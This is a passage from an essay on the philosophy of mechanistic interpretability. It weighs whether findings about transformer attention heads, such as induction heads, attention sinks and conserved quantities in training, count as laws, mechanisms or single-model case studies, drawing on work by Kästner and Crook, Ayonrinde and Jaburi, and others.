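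The formula that uses batch size and context length to predict when a model forms induction heads fits this programme well. It is quantitative and testable, and its exponents, like those of the scaling laws, are fitted to data rather than derived from a theory. Even the claim that every model has an induction head is partly about an aggregate, because it concerns the highest score among all of a model's heads.

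However, laws about single heads are also possible. One of Simon and colleagues' own examples is that symmetries in a network, including one between a head's query and key matrices, keep certain quantities constant during idealised training. Consider a head with one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$, where the loss depends only on the product $qk$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that product. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps,

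$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -gk, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = -gq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(q^2 - k^2\right) = -2gqk + 2gqk = 0$$

A head that starts with $q = 3$ and $k = 0$ and reaches $k = 4$ must have $q = 5$, because $q^2 - k^2$ stays constant. The same calculation with full matrices shows that $W_QW_Q^T - W_KW_K^T$ stays constant in a head without rotary embeddings. Both results are idealisations, because ordinary training takes finite steps and often uses a more complicated algorithm.

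This law covers every such head but does not describe what any of them does. The sink theorem does concern a head's job, but only because that job has an exact mathematical definition. The main obstacle to laws about heads may therefore be that most of their jobs lack such a definition, rather than that heads are single components. Induction is an exception, which may be why it has been the subject of more theory than other jobs.

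### Mechanisms without laws

Many explanations in biology describe how something works without citing a universal law. Williams and colleagues draw on this tradition, which owes much to Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000). In their account, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is one step in a larger process, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing itself.

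One reason to prefer mechanisms is that deriving a fact from a law doesn't always explain it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy. Given the sun's angle, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but only the first calculation explains its result.

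The dispersion theorem allows deductions in both directions too. We can use the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores to deduce the largest weight any token can receive. If we observe a weight of 50% on one token among a million, we can deduce that the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 13.8. The scores explain the weight in both cases because the head computes its weights from its scores, but the theorem's inequality alone doesn't show that causal order.

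In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as life scientists study organisms. This means breaking a behaviour down into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and putting the parts back together to check the account. Their main example is a group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The group spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters.

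Chris Olah's team first generated images that strongly activated each of these neurons, then traced the neurons' connections back to the input. The neurons might have been responding to a few familiar curved objects instead of curves in general, so the team tested them on artificial images and found that colour and fill made no difference. Finally, the team set a curve detector's weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, since a wrong account would probably have failed it. The explanation would still be correct for InceptionV1 even if no other network had curve detectors.

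The account of how induction heads work explains what happens in models that have them, even if other models lack them. But even when describing a mechanism in a single model, researchers still need to state which prompts the description covers, because different cues can guide the same head, as they do with head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

Kästner and Crook also rely on some generalisation across models. To the objection that developers release large models faster than researchers can study them, they reply partly that insights about one language model may carry over to others. They cite a theoretical argument that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should develop similar internal functions, and a trend among developers towards similar architectures. Both reasons are plausible, but the evidence on heads is mixed. For example, copy suppression heads have opposite effects on the Mary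 and John task in Pythia and GPT-2 small. Anyone who relies on such transfers has to test them across models, whether or not they call the result a law.

Supporters of mechanisms also disagree about whether a network has a single correct explanation. Williams and colleagues think that researchers can divide a network in several useful ways, depending on whether they want, for example, to control its outputs or understand how it generalises. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's own computations contain an ideal explanation of its behaviour. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer.

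Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes two teams whose explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task both appeared valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. A pluralist can accept explanations at different levels, but not two that contradict each other about the same steps. Comparing the proposed steps with the network's activity might show that one explanation is wrong. This may not always work, because in some of the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, several algorithms matched the internal activity.

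### The contingency of training recipes

John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1995 that biology has no laws of its own. Some generalisations about living things follow from mathematics, physics or chemistry, so they aren't distinctively biological. The rest describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different. Mendel's law, for example, depends on a way of passing on genes that itself evolved.

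Beatty's argument was about organisms, but it can be applied to transformers. Some claims about heads follow from mathematics, such as the dispersion theorem and Feng and Li's result about heads that share values. The rest depend on choices developers happened to make. Trained models contain induction heads, for example, but leaving copyable tokens out of the loss makes these heads fewer and weaker. Gated attention can remove sinks, and choosing AdamW over Adam can make heads more stable across seeds. If developers had made other choices, different heads might be common.

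But a generalisation can still be lawlike if it includes the choices as conditions. We can also use the relation between repetition in the training text and the formation of induction heads to make predictions about models that nobody chose to train. A defender of the contingency argument can reply that such conditions are never complete. "Ordinary text", for instance, may have properties that matter but that nobody has identified. This possibility is a good reason to test claims on unusual datasets, but it doesn't show that the search for conditions must fail.

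In a stronger form of contingency, the same starting conditions could have led to different outcomes. This is hard to test in evolution, which biologists can repeat only on a small scale, but much easier in neural networks, which researchers can retrain with another seed or with one deliberate change. The results on previous-token heads suggest that contingency is a matter of degree, since the heads' timing recurs across seeds but their layer varies.

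Results outside language models also suggest that different designs can lead to similar outcomes. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. They compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar solutions to similar problems. One cause could be common structure in data. Word frequencies, for example, follow roughly the same power law in many languages. But similar outputs don't show that the networks contain similar parts. How much their internal representations seem to converge also depends on how similarity is measured, and the same is true when researchers match heads across seeds.

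### One model at a time

Some researchers may prefer to study each important model as a case rather than look for laws. This has practical advantages, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that model, and it can't tell from a law that holds in 95% of models whether its own is an exception.

Kästner and Crook use a failure of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to show the value of looking inside a particular model. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to explain the failure and predict similar ones.

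Neural networks are also unusually well suited to case studies, because researchers can read every weight, repeat an experiment exactly and change any part. Automated tools reduce the work further: ACDC can search a model for circuits, ACC++ can trace one for each prompt, and researchers can calculate Feng and Li's score for every head in a new model without running it. If a property is that easy to measure, there may be little need to predict it.

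Automated case studies depend on generalisations about the tools they use. A researcher who runs ACDC on a new model assumes that it works there as it did on models whose circuits are known. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches for circuits that copy the same kind of word produced substantially different lists of edges. A report based on one search would therefore reflect that search as well as the model. Researchers have to compare results across searches, prompts and models to find out which parts are reliable.

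Trott's work supports two further replies. First, a description of particular heads in one model is of little use for predicting what a retrained copy will contain. Second, the five axes of correspondence let a researcher apply a claim about a head's function or when it forms to another model without claiming that the head will be in the same place. Trott's results on previous-token heads came from comparing 36 models, and a study of any one of them could not have shown that the timing recurs.

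Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more critical. They compare listing all the features in one model to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They also claim that sciences in which researchers seek laws have tended to progress faster. Biology is an awkward example for this claim because it has progressed a great deal, even though, as they note, it is often considered a descriptive science.

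Case studies are most useful when the question is about one model, and they also provide the data for generalisations. Generalisations make new case studies easier by suggesting which functions to look for and roughly when they should form.

### Ranking claims that fall short of laws

A claim can be valuable without being a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One virtue is lawfulness, or appeal to general laws or universal principles. Others include accuracy, simplicity, and fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed.

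They define several virtues mathematically. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for observations together than one at a time:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose two models both have a certain head. Under one explanation, each model had an independent 50% chance of developing it, so the probability of both having it is 0.25 and the co-explanation is zero. Under another, both models inherited the head, or its absence, from a common ancestor that had a 50% chance of developing it. The probability of both having it is then 0.5, and the co-explanation is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Unification is co-explanation averaged over the data that could have occurred.

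A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve its fit enough to justify the added complexity. Umphrey and Umphrey's prediction that the correlation would reach 0.50 in every model does poorly by this standard. Adding "except Pythia 2.8B" would make it fit all seven results, and nothing in the theory explains why that model should be different.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods of producing or evaluating explanations, and none does well on lawfulness. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, fruitfulness and lawfulness, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few principles that predict which circuits a network will contain. Compact proofs, the method of Gross and colleagues that turns an explanation into a guaranteed bound on performance, get the highest rating for lawfulness,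 but it is only middling. It is still unclear how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

In their framework, laws are valuable because they can simplify and connect mechanistic explanations, but are not a substitute for them. A valid mechanistic explanation must give a step-by-step causal chain within the model, and a scaling law would not do this however general it was.

The five cases rank differently on these virtues than on lawhood alone. The theorems are the most lawful and the hardest to vary, but how much they can predict about language models is uncertain. The induction-head account does better overall because it includes a causal mechanism, makes predictions that could fail, and uses one pair of heads to explain copying across many models and kinds of words. Scaled idempotence is simple and precise, but it has no known consequences for behaviour. The timing of previous-token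 heads is also precise, but evidence about their effects across seeds is missing. The shared core for copying does better than any single list of edges because it explains more than one extraction.

This ranking involves judgement, since the framework doesn't assign weights to the virtues. Researchers also often explain heads without stating how probable the explanation makes each result, so calculating co-explanation would require further assumptions. The virtues are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in an explanation than for scoring it.

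### Disagreements about facts and about words

Part of the dispute between laws and mechanisms is about terminology. Posner and colleagues treat scientific laws as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope. On this usage, the account of induction heads becomes more lawlike as researchers find that it holds in more models, and they don't have to choose between calling it a law and calling it a mechanism. Supporters of laws and of mechanisms could agree about how the two heads work, what ablation does and which models lack them, but still disagree about whether to call the account a law.

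This usage doesn't fit every case. The constancy of $q^2 - k^2$ follows from the equations of training, and it is hard to see what parts and activities it would have. Whether to call such a result a law of transformers or simply mathematics is also a question about words, because both sides accept the proof. The same is true of a regularity limited to one training recipe. Someone who reserves "law" for universal statements won't call it a law, but should make the same predictions about the next seed as someone who does.

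Other disagreements are about facts. If Simon and colleagues are right, theorists should increasingly be able to predict what training will produce from the data, architecture and training settings. If the results depend on incidental details as much as a sceptic might think, such predictions will keep failing when the training setup changes in ways nobody thought to list. Predicting the share of strong heads in a new model before training it would be a useful test, but nobody can do this yet.

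Kästner and Crook's expectation that mechanisms transfer between language models is also testable. Researchers could describe a mechanism in one model family, write down what a particular patch should do in another, and then run the experiment. If such predictions usually succeeded, studying every model from scratch would waste effort. If they usually failed, even between models with similar designs and abilities, the case for studying models one at a time would be strong.
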